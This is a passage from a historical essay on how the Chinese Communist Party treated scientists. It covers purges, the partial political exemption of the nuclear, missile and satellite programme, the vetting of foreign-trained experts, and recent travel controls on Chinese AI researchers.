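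This small exemption rested entirely on the scientists' usefulness. Zhang argued that they were scarce, not that they were innocent or had a right to speak, so his argument did little for young researchers whom the Academy could replace.

### "Red and expert"

Mao accepted that China needed scientists, but he thought it could train new ones. In July 1957 he wrote that the working class needed "its own army" of scientists, professors and technicians, and he allowed ten to fifteen years to build it. The slogan for such people was "red and expert", meaning loyal to the Party and good at their work. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Red and Expert* traces the slogan to the 1957 campaign. Someone with skill but no political commitment was called a "white expert".

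Mao's slogan demanded both loyalty and competence. In *Red And Expert* (Mao, 1958) he criticised "empty-headed politicos" as well as technicians who ignored politics. In practice, being "white", or politically unreliable, was much more dangerous than being incompetent. During the Great Leap Forward, which began that year, activists "pulled white flags" by attacking researchers who did theoretical work or worked without the Party's guidance. A Shanghai publisher brought out a volume of scientists' self-criticisms.

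Some basic research went ahead under political justifications. In 1958 the Academy and several universities began trying to make insulin from scratch. The Academy's leaders defended the project by appealing to national prestige, socialist cooperation and the writings of Friedrich Engels, and it survived into the Cultural Revolution.

### Measuring the harm

Zeng and Eisenman (2018), in *The price of persecution*, compared counties and found that those where the Party had labelled a larger share of the population as rightists had lower education levels and weaker economies until at least 2000. They attribute this to the loss of educated people, who were already scarce. The Hong Kong thesis points to the loss of schoolteachers in particular, since children in a county that lost its teachers in 1957 would continue to receive a worse education.

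He and Wu examined a quicker and deadlier effect. They used local histories to count the people purged in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county, and compared how much death rates rose during the Great Leap in heavily and lightly purged counties. In a famine year, the expected death rate was 26 per thousand in a county with 55 victims and 28 per thousand in one with 226. The chance that officials would take so much grain that villagers kept less than 165 kilograms each, roughly subsistence level, was also 11 percentage points higher in the second county. He and Wu think that officials who survived the purge were so frightened that they reported imaginary harvests to prove their loyalty, and then had to seize real grain to match.

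A county with more purges might have had more fanatical leaders. He and Wu therefore compared counties on either side of the old front line in the civil war. Those just south of it, which the Communists took later, had roughly twice as many purge victims in 1957 and about a fifth higher mortality in 1960. Two earlier campaigns of repression show no such link with the famine. This is fairly strong evidence, but the southern counties probably also had more officials left over from the old government. If those officials behaved differently in the famine for reasons unrelated to the purge, the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting deaths to it.

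If the purge made the famine worse, some of the lasting damage that Zeng and Eisenman found may have come from hunger rather than from the loss of teachers. Places that suffered in 1957 may have suffered again in the Cultural Revolution. Comparing counties cannot easily separate these causes.

These studies measure schooling, output, grain and deaths, not scientific discoveries or papers. The counties in He and Wu's data account for about 250,000 victims, less than half the official total, and the missing victims presumably include many people at universities and institutes in the big cities. Even with complete data, comparing counties would miss any loss shared by all of them, such as a new crop variety or a semiconductor industry that China went without because the people who might have produced it were digging ditches.

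### The retreat of 1961

The famine forced the leadership to relax its control over scientists. In June 1961 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran science policy for both civilian and military work, oversaw a directive known as the Fourteen Articles. Under one article, officials were to take a broad view of what counted as practical, and not to neglect exploratory research merely because nobody could yet see a use for it. Chinese scientists also remember the directive for its promise of five days of the six-day week for research instead of political meetings and manual labour. In February 1962 Zhou and the vice premier Chen Yi told a conference in Guangzhou that scientists were no longer bourgeois but part of the working class.

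Wang traces the directive to Nie's worry that the Great Leap was damaging "advanced technologies", the official code for the nuclear and missile programmes. The retreat was only partial, because the Party did not withdraw its 1957 verdicts and nothing bound Mao to the new rules. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution. Zhang Jinfu was among its victims, and radicals attacked Nie for caring too much about modernisation and too little about revolution.

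## Partly exempting one programme from politics: the bomb, the missile and the satellite

Between 1955 and 1970 China built an atomic bomb, a missile to carry it, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite. Officials later called the effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite", counting the missile as the second bomb because the Chinese words for the two share a character. The programme, which is the usual example of exemption from political demands, continued through the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the famine and the early Cultural Revolution, and relied on the Western-trained scientists whom the two political campaigns targeted.

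The weapons programme had priority almost throughout, but its exemption from politics was patchy and sometimes failed. Priority meant getting the best engineers and the first delivery of steel, while exemption meant keeping those engineers at work when other institutes sent theirs to denunciation meetings or to the fields.

### Why Mao wanted the bomb

The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s (*China's space development history*, Erickson 2014). Mao had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he wanted one. He raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1954, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China, and offered only a small research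 reactor. On 15 January 1955 Mao and other leaders heard reports from two geology officials and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a weapons programme.

Mao approached Khrushchev about the bomb two months before the American defence treaty with Taiwan of December 1954. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* repeats the view that the treaty finally prompted Mao to seek the bomb, but it may only have hurried him along.

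Leaders' statements at the time support a foreign motive. In *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, Zhou (1955) told the cabinet on 31 January 1955 that the Americans were using the threat of war over Taiwan to frighten China. He thought Chinese people were wrong to deride the bomb. He also complained that one physicist was stuck in an administrative job at Zhejiang University despite repeated requests to transfer him. Zhou said he would now order the transfer, and he warned his listeners not to hide anyone else with useful skills.

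China wanted standing as well as safety. In 1958 Mao said that without nuclear weapons "others don't think what we say carries weight" (quoted in Leveringhaus 2022, *How China learned to love the bomb*). The satellite had even more to do with standing. Zhang (2010), in *The Cold War, Space Exploration, and the Sino-US Relationship, 1956-1970*, traces it to the launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, in October 1957. Chinese newspapers reported how respectfully Western officials had begun to speak of the Soviet Union, and Mao concluded that a satellite could make the West treat China as an equal. He announced in 1958 that China would have one. A theory in which rulers adopt technology to avoid being conquered explains the bomb better than the satellite.

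The twelve-year science plan of 1956 turned some of these wishes into assignments. Hundreds of experts worked on the plan, which was more a compromise between Mao and Zhou, and between the state and its scientists, than the blueprint of a united leadership. The published text still lacks its section on defence. The state's science budget grew from roughly $15 million in 1955 to almost $100 million in 1956, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*. In May 1956 Zhou decided to develop missiles without waiting until everything was ready, and in October the defence ministry opened a missile institute, the Fifth Academy, under Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States had deported the year before.

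### Soviet help and its withdrawal

Khrushchev became more generous as he came to need Mao. Shen and Xia argue that he traded nuclear technology for Mao's support in his struggle for power in Moscow. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to help China look for uranium and to build it a research reactor. In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him, and Mao backed him. That October the Soviet Union signed an agreement to give China a short-range missile and a prototype bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

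Soviet specialists lectured in China on how to make a bomb, but each had orders to cover only his own part of a 1951 design. In the summer of 1958, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. It also stalled when the Soviets asked to examine an American missile that had landed in China without exploding. Khrushchev began to think that Mao was too reckless to have nuclear weapons. By one Russian account, the prototype bomb sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it.

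In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending the delivery to avoid upsetting talks with the West on a test ban. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had gone home. Of the 30 nuclear plants and other projects Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete, and another nine shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials.

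### An argument about money

In July 1959 Zhou passed on the leadership's decision to start over and build a bomb within eight years. The famine soon made this plan hard to defend, and in 1961 and 1962 leaders argued over whether such a poor country could afford these weapons. According to Erickson, Mao explicitly supported continuing, and leaders meeting at Beidaihe in 1961 agreed. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said in August 1962 that China should make its own advanced weapons "even with the last penny". He told his colleagues that the weapons would help him do his job.

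In November 1962 the leadership created a special committee under Zhou, which could give orders across ministries and had fifteen members by 1964. The committee ran the nuclear programme and, from March 1965, the missile programme too.

The doubts in Erickson's account concern the economy. Nobody seems to have argued that a bomb would weaken the Party at home, and it is hard to see how it could have, since protesters could not use a warhead kept in a guarded bunker. China's choice matches what the theory of fearful rulers predicts, but it is a poor test of that theory because the leaders faced a foreign threat and a large bill, but no serious conflict between the weapon and their own power.

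### What priority brought

The guidelines for the weapons programme, issued in July 1958, required any other project for the country's reconstruction to "take second place". Officials had already begun to give the programme priority. In 1956 the head of the army's engineering institute promised the Fifth Academy any specialists it named, and others as well. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the programme, and 33 agency heads agreed to transfer 30 leading specialists and more than a hundred graduates to the academy. By 1961 China had fourteen missile factories with over 15,000 workers.

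The best single record of these privileges is the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), issued on 16 July in the middle of the famine. For the nuclear ministry, which had the cover name Second Ministry of Machine Building, the leadership ordered:

- the transfer of 86 senior scientists and engineers and 92 managers and officials, all to arrive before October;
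- first claim on graduates from designated departments at two universities;
- several established instrument factories, and priority in the work of others;
- about 50 medical researchers and doctors, a hospital in Beijing for its patients until it had its own, and a sanatorium taken from the trade unions;
- a separate account for medicines, and military transport for all its goods.

None of this exempted the programme from politics. The order doesn't excuse anyone from political meetings, and the 92 managers and officials included Party secretaries. The Central Committee was expanding the Party's presence in the nuclear industry while also sending in more doctors.

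The programme's chiefs also had direct access to China's top leaders. Qian Xuesen advised Mao and Zhou in person, and in 1964 he gave Mao lessons in science. A former subordinate recalled that the leaders listened to Qian and that "he got us the funding".

### How far politics stopped at the door

The evidence for actual exemption comes mostly from official histories. According to one that Erickson quotes, the Fifth Academy kept political movements "to a minimum scale" between 1957 and 1961, and its intellectuals suffered much less than those elsewhere. When the Great Leap Forward inspired demands for unrealistically ambitious missiles, Nie resisted them. During the famine, the navy and four military regions sent the Academy special rations reserved for its scientific and technical staff.

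Even so, the exemption was not secure. In 1961 Nie had to step in to stop zealous officials from expelling recruits on political grounds, and to bring key experts back from the countryside. Many people in the nuclear programme were starving by 1960. The exemption also did nothing for people the programme would want to hire but had not yet recruited. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign the Party labelled 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates as rightists and sent them to the countryside, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*.

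From 1961 the Fourteen Articles, Nie's directive protecting research time, eased political pressure on research institutes generally. The atomic bomb's designers made their main theoretical and experimental advances between 1960 and the end of 1962, and for much of that time the pressure was easing on other scientists as well. This makes it harder to attribute the bomb to the programme's exemption from politics.

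The programme benefited from being allowed to fail. In March 1962 the first DF-2, a missile of China's own design, failed in its test flight because of basic design flaws. Nie told the test crew that they would learn from it, and the government moved money from other fields to missiles. The next DF-2 test, in June 1964, succeeded. A few years before the first test, officials had punished people in other fields for much less.

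### The results

The first nuclear test shows how closely Party leaders supervised the work. Taylor Fravel, a historian of Chinese strategy, describes it in *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from his book *Active Defense*. Zhou had a telephone line from his office to the test site. In September 1964 his committee split between testing in October and waiting for spring. On 21 September Zhou wrote to Mao asking for a decision within three days, because the preparations would take at least twenty. Mao preferred the earlier date because he saw the bomb as a way to scare people. Zhou limited knowledge of the timing to eight people and code-named the bomb "Miss Qiu" and the tower her "dressing table". At 1:30 a.m. on 11 October, Zhou (1964) told the other leaders that the test would be between the 15th and the 20th, depending on the weather.

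| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | An atomic bomb of about 22 kilotons explodes on a tower in the Xinjiang desert |
| 14 May 1965 | An aircraft drops an atomic bomb |
| 27 October 1966 | A DF-2A missile carries a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres |
| 17 June 1967 | China tests a hydrogen bomb |
| 24 April 1970 | China launches its first satellite, Dongfanghong-1 |

Soon after the first test, Zhou told the programme's managers to drop a bomb from the air in 1965, put a warhead on a missile in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967. They met all three dates. The satellite took twelve years from Mao's announcement, partly because the space projects stalled between 1959 and 1965 while the bomb and the missile took priority. It weighed more than the first satellites of the four earlier space powers combined.

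*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* puts the cost of the nuclear programme at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, an estimate that goes back to John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). Any estimate is probably rough, because so many of the staff, factories and hospital beds came from other ministries.

### The Cultural Revolution

After 1966 the programme's protectors could no longer keep politics out. By 1967 the nuclear ministry and the missile ministry, which had grown out of the Fifth Academy, had each split into rival factions. In 1968 members of a rival faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a British-trained specialist in rocket materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had led much of the early satellite work, killed himself the same year.

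Zhou told the military officers who had taken over the missile ministry to draw up a list of experts for the state to protect, and he sent bodyguards to some of the experts. Qian Xuesen was one of about fifty leading scientists in Beijing with this protection. A museum in Beijing has since identified more than 17,000 researchers who took part in the programme, so nearly all of them did not have it.

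The worst violence described in accounts of the programme took place at Base 221, the centre in the far western province of Qinghai that developed and built the warheads. A bureau of the nuclear ministry set up in 1958 was responsible for building the base, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). One widely repeated account is that more than 4,000 staff had been persecuted there by September 1971, of whom over 310 were permanently disabled, over 40 killed themselves and five were executed. The account is plausible, but its exact figures are hard to verify. Erickson, using an official defence history, confirms that middle-ranking and senior weapons staff were persecuted, but gives no totals. The original records remain closed, even to trusted researchers in China's own weapons laboratories, as Kulacki notes in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (2015).

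The turmoil also delayed the work. China launched its satellite in April 1970, but according to the official history it could have done so by the end of 1968. Most of the scientists and engineers working on the intercontinental missile went to the countryside, which nearly stopped the project for a long time. Because of the unrest, the army also posted several hundred thousand militiamen to guard the telephone lines before the satellite launch.

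Patronage failed partly because the patrons were in danger themselves. Nie came under attack, and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, who had helped Zhou shield the programme from Mao's enthusiasms, lost his post in the purge. The exemption had no basis in law, so it depended on the influence of whoever was defending it at the time. Mao wanted the bomb more than anyone and sometimes intervened to protect the programme, but he had also started the movement that was wrecking it.

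### Did Red Guards launch a nuclear missile?

In November 2014 an American journalist wrote that Red Guards, the radical students and workers of the Cultural Revolution, had fired a nuclear-armed missile over populated areas, perhaps without permission. If this were true, the Party would have lost control of a nuclear weapon, which is much worse than losing control of a laboratory.

The launch did happen, on 27 October 1966, and the missile flew over an area where about 10,000 civilians lived. But according to Kulacki, who works on Chinese nuclear policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, Mao and Zhou authorised it and Nie supervised it. In March, months before the Cultural Revolution began, Zhou had chaired the meeting that decided on the test, where he said that an accident would be a crime against the Chinese people. The journalist had relied on an earlier case study whose only source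 for the story was an extract from Nie's memoirs, but Nie describes a careful decision by the leadership.

Kulacki finds that officials feared the opposite, that radicals would delay the test. Red Guards were seizing trains all over China, and the managers in Qinghai begged Zhou to stop them from taking the train that would carry the warheads. Nie asked Zhou for an order banning wall posters, denunciation meetings and mass protests inside the nuclear complex.

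State-approved histories could be hiding an embarrassing lapse, as Kulacki concedes, but the only source cited as evidence of one contradicts the claim. The leadership probably kept command of the weapons in 1966, though it did not keep order among the people who made them.

### What explains the success

Soviet help explains much of the programme's success. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. Between 1955 and 1959 the Soviet Union sent 233 experts to work on the nuclear industry, and some 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid, on the grounds that the Soviets broke promises and China stayed on schedule after they left. That evidence shows that China could finish the work without Soviet help, but China may still have needed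 that help to start.

The official nuclear history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), supports Shen and Xia. China had been preparing to make both enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs. When the Soviets left, they had largely built the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and it had most of its equipment. At the plutonium reactor, workers had only dug the hole and poured the concrete base. The ministry therefore suspended work on plutonium and concentrated on uranium. Chinese institutes set up makeshift production of the gas the Soviets had promised for the plant, and had usable gas by December 1960. After more hard and inventive work by the Chinese, the plant produced its first bomb-grade uranium on 14 January 1964, nine months before the test.

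China had less Soviet help with the hydrogen bomb, since the Soviet lecturers had covered only an old atomic design. It tested one 32 months after its first atomic bomb, which is strong evidence that its own scientists were very good.

It also helped that other countries had already built atomic bombs. Three had done so by the time Mao decided to pursue one in 1955, so he knew that a bomb was possible and would be able to tell when China had one. A government can more easily keep funding a project through failures when it knows the project can succeed. By contrast, China had no foreign help or model to copy for solid-fuel rockets, and its designers combed foreign publications for hints about propellants. The special committee chose a solid-fuel missile for submarines in 1967, but the first successful launch came only in October 1982.

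*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the slow progress of the submarine missile to the navy being worse than the army at protecting its projects from politics. But according to Erickson, the same missile ministry that built the land-based rockets was also developing this one. Politics clearly did harm, because the Cultural Revolution repeatedly halted work on the missile's motors, but the lack of a model to copy probably also accounts for much of the delay.

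Erickson most often compares the missile and satellite programmes with aviation. The Cultural Revolution devastated aviation, which had no protectors of the same rank, but only slowed missiles and satellites. The contrast suggests that exemption mattered, but aviation had also lost the contest for money and engineers years before. Qian Xuesen and others had persuaded the leadership to favour missiles because China's bomber could not reach Moscow or Washington from any Chinese base. Aviation therefore lacked both priority and protection, so the comparison can't establish which mattered more.

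A comparison within the nuclear programme is more helpful. Workers broke ground in September 1965 on a test reactor for a nuclear submarine, which already had the leadership's approval and a target date of 1970. Two years later, with the Cultural Revolution under way, they had finished only the earth and rock work for the main building, and none of the fourteen laboratories. In August 1967 the Central Military Commission, the top military body, sent a special letter demanding progress, and in July 1968 Mao ordered troops to help. The laboratories were finished by the end of 1969 and the reactor in April 1970. Official priority had not been enough, because the project also needed someone to suppress the factional fighting around it. However, the same orders brought extra labour and support from other ministries, and the official historians had reason to flatter Mao and the army.

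The partial exemption from politics probably had little effect on when China tested its first bomb, which depended more on Soviet equipment and on the resources that Chinese leaders diverted from everything else. The exemption mattered most after 1966, when work on the satellite, the submarine reactor and the long-range missile might have stopped altogether without some protection, as much of the country's research did.

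### How much control the Party gave up

The Party gave up some control of people by excusing weapons scientists from part of the political activity that others had to attend, and by letting men with suspect backgrounds handle its most secret work. It also gave up a little control of ideas, at least about physics and engineering. The political scientist Jacques Hymans credits the programme's efficiency to "professional autonomy", meaning that Nie delegated daily research to the experts.

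The Party kept its control of organisations and money. The scientists worked for ministries and military institutes, had no body of their own that could bargain with the leadership, and could not take their skills to another employer. The Party also controlled public information more tightly than usual, since it could keep even the existence of the work secret. Yu Min, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, remained anonymous for more than 30 years.

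Party leaders also kept control of the technology. According to Fravel, Mao and Zhou set the policy that China would never use nuclear weapons first, and officers had to plan within it. Under a military text of 1996, the missile force could still strike back only on the order of the Central Military Commission. The public would never handle the technology, so the leaders did not have to trust the public with it.

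So the Party conceded little compared with what it gained militarily. It tolerated a few thousand useful people in closed institutes, and it could withdraw that tolerance, as it often did in the Cultural Revolution. The case is good evidence that leaders will put up with experts whose politics they distrust when they badly want a weapon. It is much weaker evidence that they will accept independent organisations or a freer public for a technology, because nobody asked them to accept either in this case.

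### The official memory

Chinese officials now treat the programme as a model of the "whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating the country's resources on one goal under central command. Deng said in 1988 that without the bombs China would not count as an influential country. By then he had approved a new high-technology programme that four veterans of the weapons work proposed to him in 1986.

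Public celebration came later. In 1999 the leadership created a medal for 23 of the scientists, including Yao Tongbin and Zhao Jiuzhang. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened its museum in 2015. In April 2018 Xi recalled that the country had "tightened our belts, gritted our teeth" to build the bombs and the satellite, and said China would have to rely on itself in the next stage of technology too.

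Leveringhaus points out that the official story leaves out Soviet cooperation. The omission makes central command look more powerful than it was. A planner who believes the story could easily conclude that concentrating people and money is enough, but the original programme also had a nearly finished Soviet plant and a goal that other countries had already reached.

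## Political trust and scientists trained abroad

Nearly all the leading designers of China's bombs and satellite had studied abroad, most of them in countries the Party regarded as enemies. The Party employed them, but used vetting to decide who could join the programme, who was promoted and who could leave the country. Exemptions eased the political demands on scientists already in the programme.

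### What officials looked at

Officials kept a personnel file on everyone in a state job and added to it throughout that person's career. In judging whether someone was reliable, they considered:

- **Class background.** After 1949 the Party sorted families into classes such as worker, poor peasant, landlord and capitalist, and children inherited the label.
- **Family.** Relatives in Taiwan or the West counted against a person, as did relatives who had served the Nationalists, the losing side in the civil war.
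- **Party membership.** Joining showed commitment and placed the member under the Party's own discipline.
- **Foreign ties.** These included degrees, former employers, friends and letters from abroad.

Officials restrict travel as a condition of the work, so they may refuse to let a scientist take a secret abroad even if they trust him with it.

The Party could see the same scientist as both valuable and suspect. The geophysicist Zhao Jiuzhang, who led much of the early satellite work, had a doctorate from Berlin in a field where China had few experts. But he was also related to Dai Jitao, a senior Nationalist, and had worked as his secretary.

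Such combinations were common because of how China had educated its scientists. Before 1949 few families could afford to send a child to university, and those that could were often landlords, merchants or officials. Chinese universities awarded hardly any research doctorates before the 1980s, so young physicists who wanted one had to go abroad. The scientists the Party needed therefore tended to have foreign degrees and class backgrounds it distrusted.

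The Party meant to replace these people with scientists who were "red and expert", but training the replacements would take longer than the leadership was willing to wait for a bomb.

### Counting the honoured scientists

In 1999 the state awarded medals to 23 scientists for their work on the weapons and satellite programme. The share of them who trained abroad is a rough measure of how much the programme relied on foreign training, though that share depends on what counts as training abroad.

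| Rule | Number of the 23 | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at a Western university | 18 | Chen Fangyun, Qian Ji, Sun Jiadong, Yu Min, Zhou Guangzhao |
| Studied at any foreign university (adds Sun, who attended a Soviet air force academy) | 19 | Chen, Qian Ji, Yu, Zhou |
| Studied or worked abroad (adds Chen, who worked for a radio company in Britain, and Zhou, who worked at a nuclear institute in the Soviet Union) | 21 | Qian Ji, Yu |

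The middle rule is the best measure of training. Of those 19, ten studied in the United States, five in Britain, two in Germany and one in France. Only Sun Jiadong, an engineer whom the air force sent to Moscow, studied in the Soviet Union.

The count shows that returnees held many of the top technical jobs, but it does not show that the Party trusted them. The leadership chose the 23 about thirty years after the main tests for what they had built, so anyone whom officials had kept out of the programme could not win a medal. Two of the 23, Zhao and the rocket specialist Yao Tongbin, died during the Cultural Revolution. By 1999 the leaders also wanted Chinese scientists abroad to come home, which gave them a reason to celebrate an earlier generation that had done so.

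The 23 also do not represent the thousands of other researchers in the programme, most of whom were presumably younger people from Chinese universities. A proper test would compare the files of scientists whom officials accepted with the files of those they rejected, but these are not public.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen went to the United States in 1935 on a scholarship, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, and helped found the rocket group that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he had a security clearance, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

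In June 1950 FBI agents accused Qian Xuesen of having belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied it, but the government withdrew his clearance, and he could no longer do much of his work. When he decided to go to China, customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government then ordered him deported as a Communist, but for five years it forbade him to leave because he knew too much about rockets.

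Chinese diplomats raised Qian's case with the Americans at talks in Geneva in August 1955. China had just freed eleven captured American airmen, and within days the United States let him go. Many accounts describe this as an exchange. American officials had also come to think the secrets he knew were out of date.

Qian Xuesen reached China in October 1955. By early 1956 he was running a new institute of mechanics at the Academy of Sciences and had sent the leadership a plan for an aviation and missile industry. By October he headed the military's missile institute. He did not join the Party until the late 1950s. His family connections were also poor by the Party's standards, since his wife's father had been a well-known Nationalist military strategist.

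This was largely because nobody else in China had comparable experience with rockets. His treatment in America probably also helped. The United States had jailed him and held him against his will, so he was unlikely to be an American agent, and his story made excellent propaganda.

Qian also took care to show his loyalty. He joined in the public criticism of rightists in 1957, and in 1989 he backed the suppression of the Tiananmen protests. In June 1958, early in the Great Leap Forward, a youth newspaper printed an article under his name arguing that sunlight could in theory support grain yields many times higher than the best then known. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, later recalled Mao saying that a scientist's article had helped persuade him to believe the inflated harvest reports. It is unclear how much of the article Qian wrote himself, and Mao had plenty of other encouragement. Even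 so, the episode illustrates how rewarding loyalty can lead experts to give a leader political support when he needs them to correct him.

### Scientists the Party accused or kept out

Qian Weichang, who was not related to Qian Xuesen, had an almost identical foreign record. He took his doctorate in Toronto and worked in the same Californian rocket group before returning in 1946. In 1957, as a vice president of Tsinghua University, he criticised the Soviet style of engineering education that China had copied. The Party labelled him a rightist and removed him from his post. He is not among the 23. Foreign ties cannot explain why Qian Xuesen ran the missile institute while Qian Weichang lost his job. Qian Weichang's criticism mattered more, and he made it at a university, where scientists had less protection.

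In 1968 radicals and military officers searched workplaces for hidden enemies, and they treated many scientists as spies because they had studied in the United States or Britain. The purge at the Qinghai weapons centre was part of this campaign. Xiao Guangyan, a petroleum chemist with a doctorate from Chicago, had returned voluntarily in 1950 to work at an institute in Dalian. Investigators there accused him of spying for the United States. He died in their custody that December, and his wife and teenage daughter killed themselves within days. Ye Qisun, a Harvard-trained physicist who had taught several of the honoured scientists, spent more than a year in detention on suspicion of working for the Nationalists. The Party eventually cleared both men.

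A foreign degree was useless for identifying spies because nearly all senior scientists had one. Investigators who relied on it could accuse almost anyone at the top of Chinese physics, and they could not tell spies from loyal scientists.

Training at home did not guarantee trust either. Yu Min, the physicist who worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design, studied at Peking University and had never been abroad. Qian Sanqiang brought him into the secret work in 1961, although by Chinese accounts colleagues had already criticised him as a "white expert" indifferent to politics. Officials judged him, like the returnees, partly by his usefulness and partly by his political conduct.

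### Recruiting from abroad again

After Mao's death China sent large numbers of students overseas, and many of the best stayed abroad. In 2008 the Party began the Thousand Talents Plan to bring them back, and its Organization Department oversaw the plan. The Party now paid extra for foreign experience, which had led to people's deaths in 1968. Recruits received a large signing bonus, research money and help with housing, and some could take a part-time post in China while keeping a job abroad. By 2017 the plan had recruited about 7,000 people, according to an American Senate investigation.

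In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the plan's programme for younger scientists attracted good researchers but not the very best. Those who accepted an offer had weaker records on average than those who turned one down. Once in China, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, largely because they had more money and bigger teams.

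American officials came to see the plan as a channel for taking technology. They investigated scientists who had joined it, and in 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in it. China stopped publicising the recruits' names. Scientists of Chinese origin in America faced suspicion because of their ties to China, as Qian had in 1950, and some left for Chinese universities.

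China's leading AI researchers depend much less on foreign training than the bomb's designers did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. The comparison is loose, since it sets a company's whole research staff against 23 celebrated leaders. Still, the Party no longer has to rely on foreign-trained experts.

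### Limits on leaving

Chinese officials in the 1950s worried about the loyalties of scientists returning from abroad, but officials dealing with AI have worried more that scientists might take knowledge out of the country.

In early 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). They feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at America's request in 2018. Those who travelled had to report their contacts in detail when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting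 the US*. This was not a formal ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters.

DeepSeek's staff soon faced a stricter measure. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not go abroad without approval. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* connects this with tighter government control of the company. But The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* points out that nobody has confirmed whether the order came from the state or from DeepSeek's own managers. The source of the order matters because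 a company may hold passports simply to stop rivals from hiring its staff. Nobody has confirmed how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees the order covered, either.

The state's role was clearer by May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that people doing "advanced AI work" of strategic importance at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies, but extending travel controls to private AI firms was new (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). A month earlier, officials had stopped the co-founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China while blocking its sale to Meta.

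On 31 July the premier, Li Qiang, issued a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents it mainly as a matter of travellers' safety and proper paperwork. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may also bar a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. This ban has no set length, while bans on two other grounds in the same article last six months to three years. The authority must give its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge them, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could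 easily cover an AI researcher.

China's internet regulator said the regulation was aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not at ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that nobody can be barred from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer, since the rule requires a violation. But they also advise technology companies to consider whether a conversation abroad might count as transferring controlled technology. If it does, a researcher could commit a violation by answering a question at a conference.

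Analysts who spoke to CNA for *'No problem at all'* (2026) thought the rules mostly formalized what officials already did, but also added powers over sensitive travel. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will only learn how widely China applies the rules from actual cases.

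The regulation doesn't contain the approval system that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan write that it adds no general requirement to seek approval before leaving the country. They distinguish a legal exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's own rules on travel and passports. They are writing about public officials, but the distinction is useful for AI companies too. The published law punishes people after they violate it, while the reported approval system applies in advance to people who have done nothing wrong, under terms that are not public.

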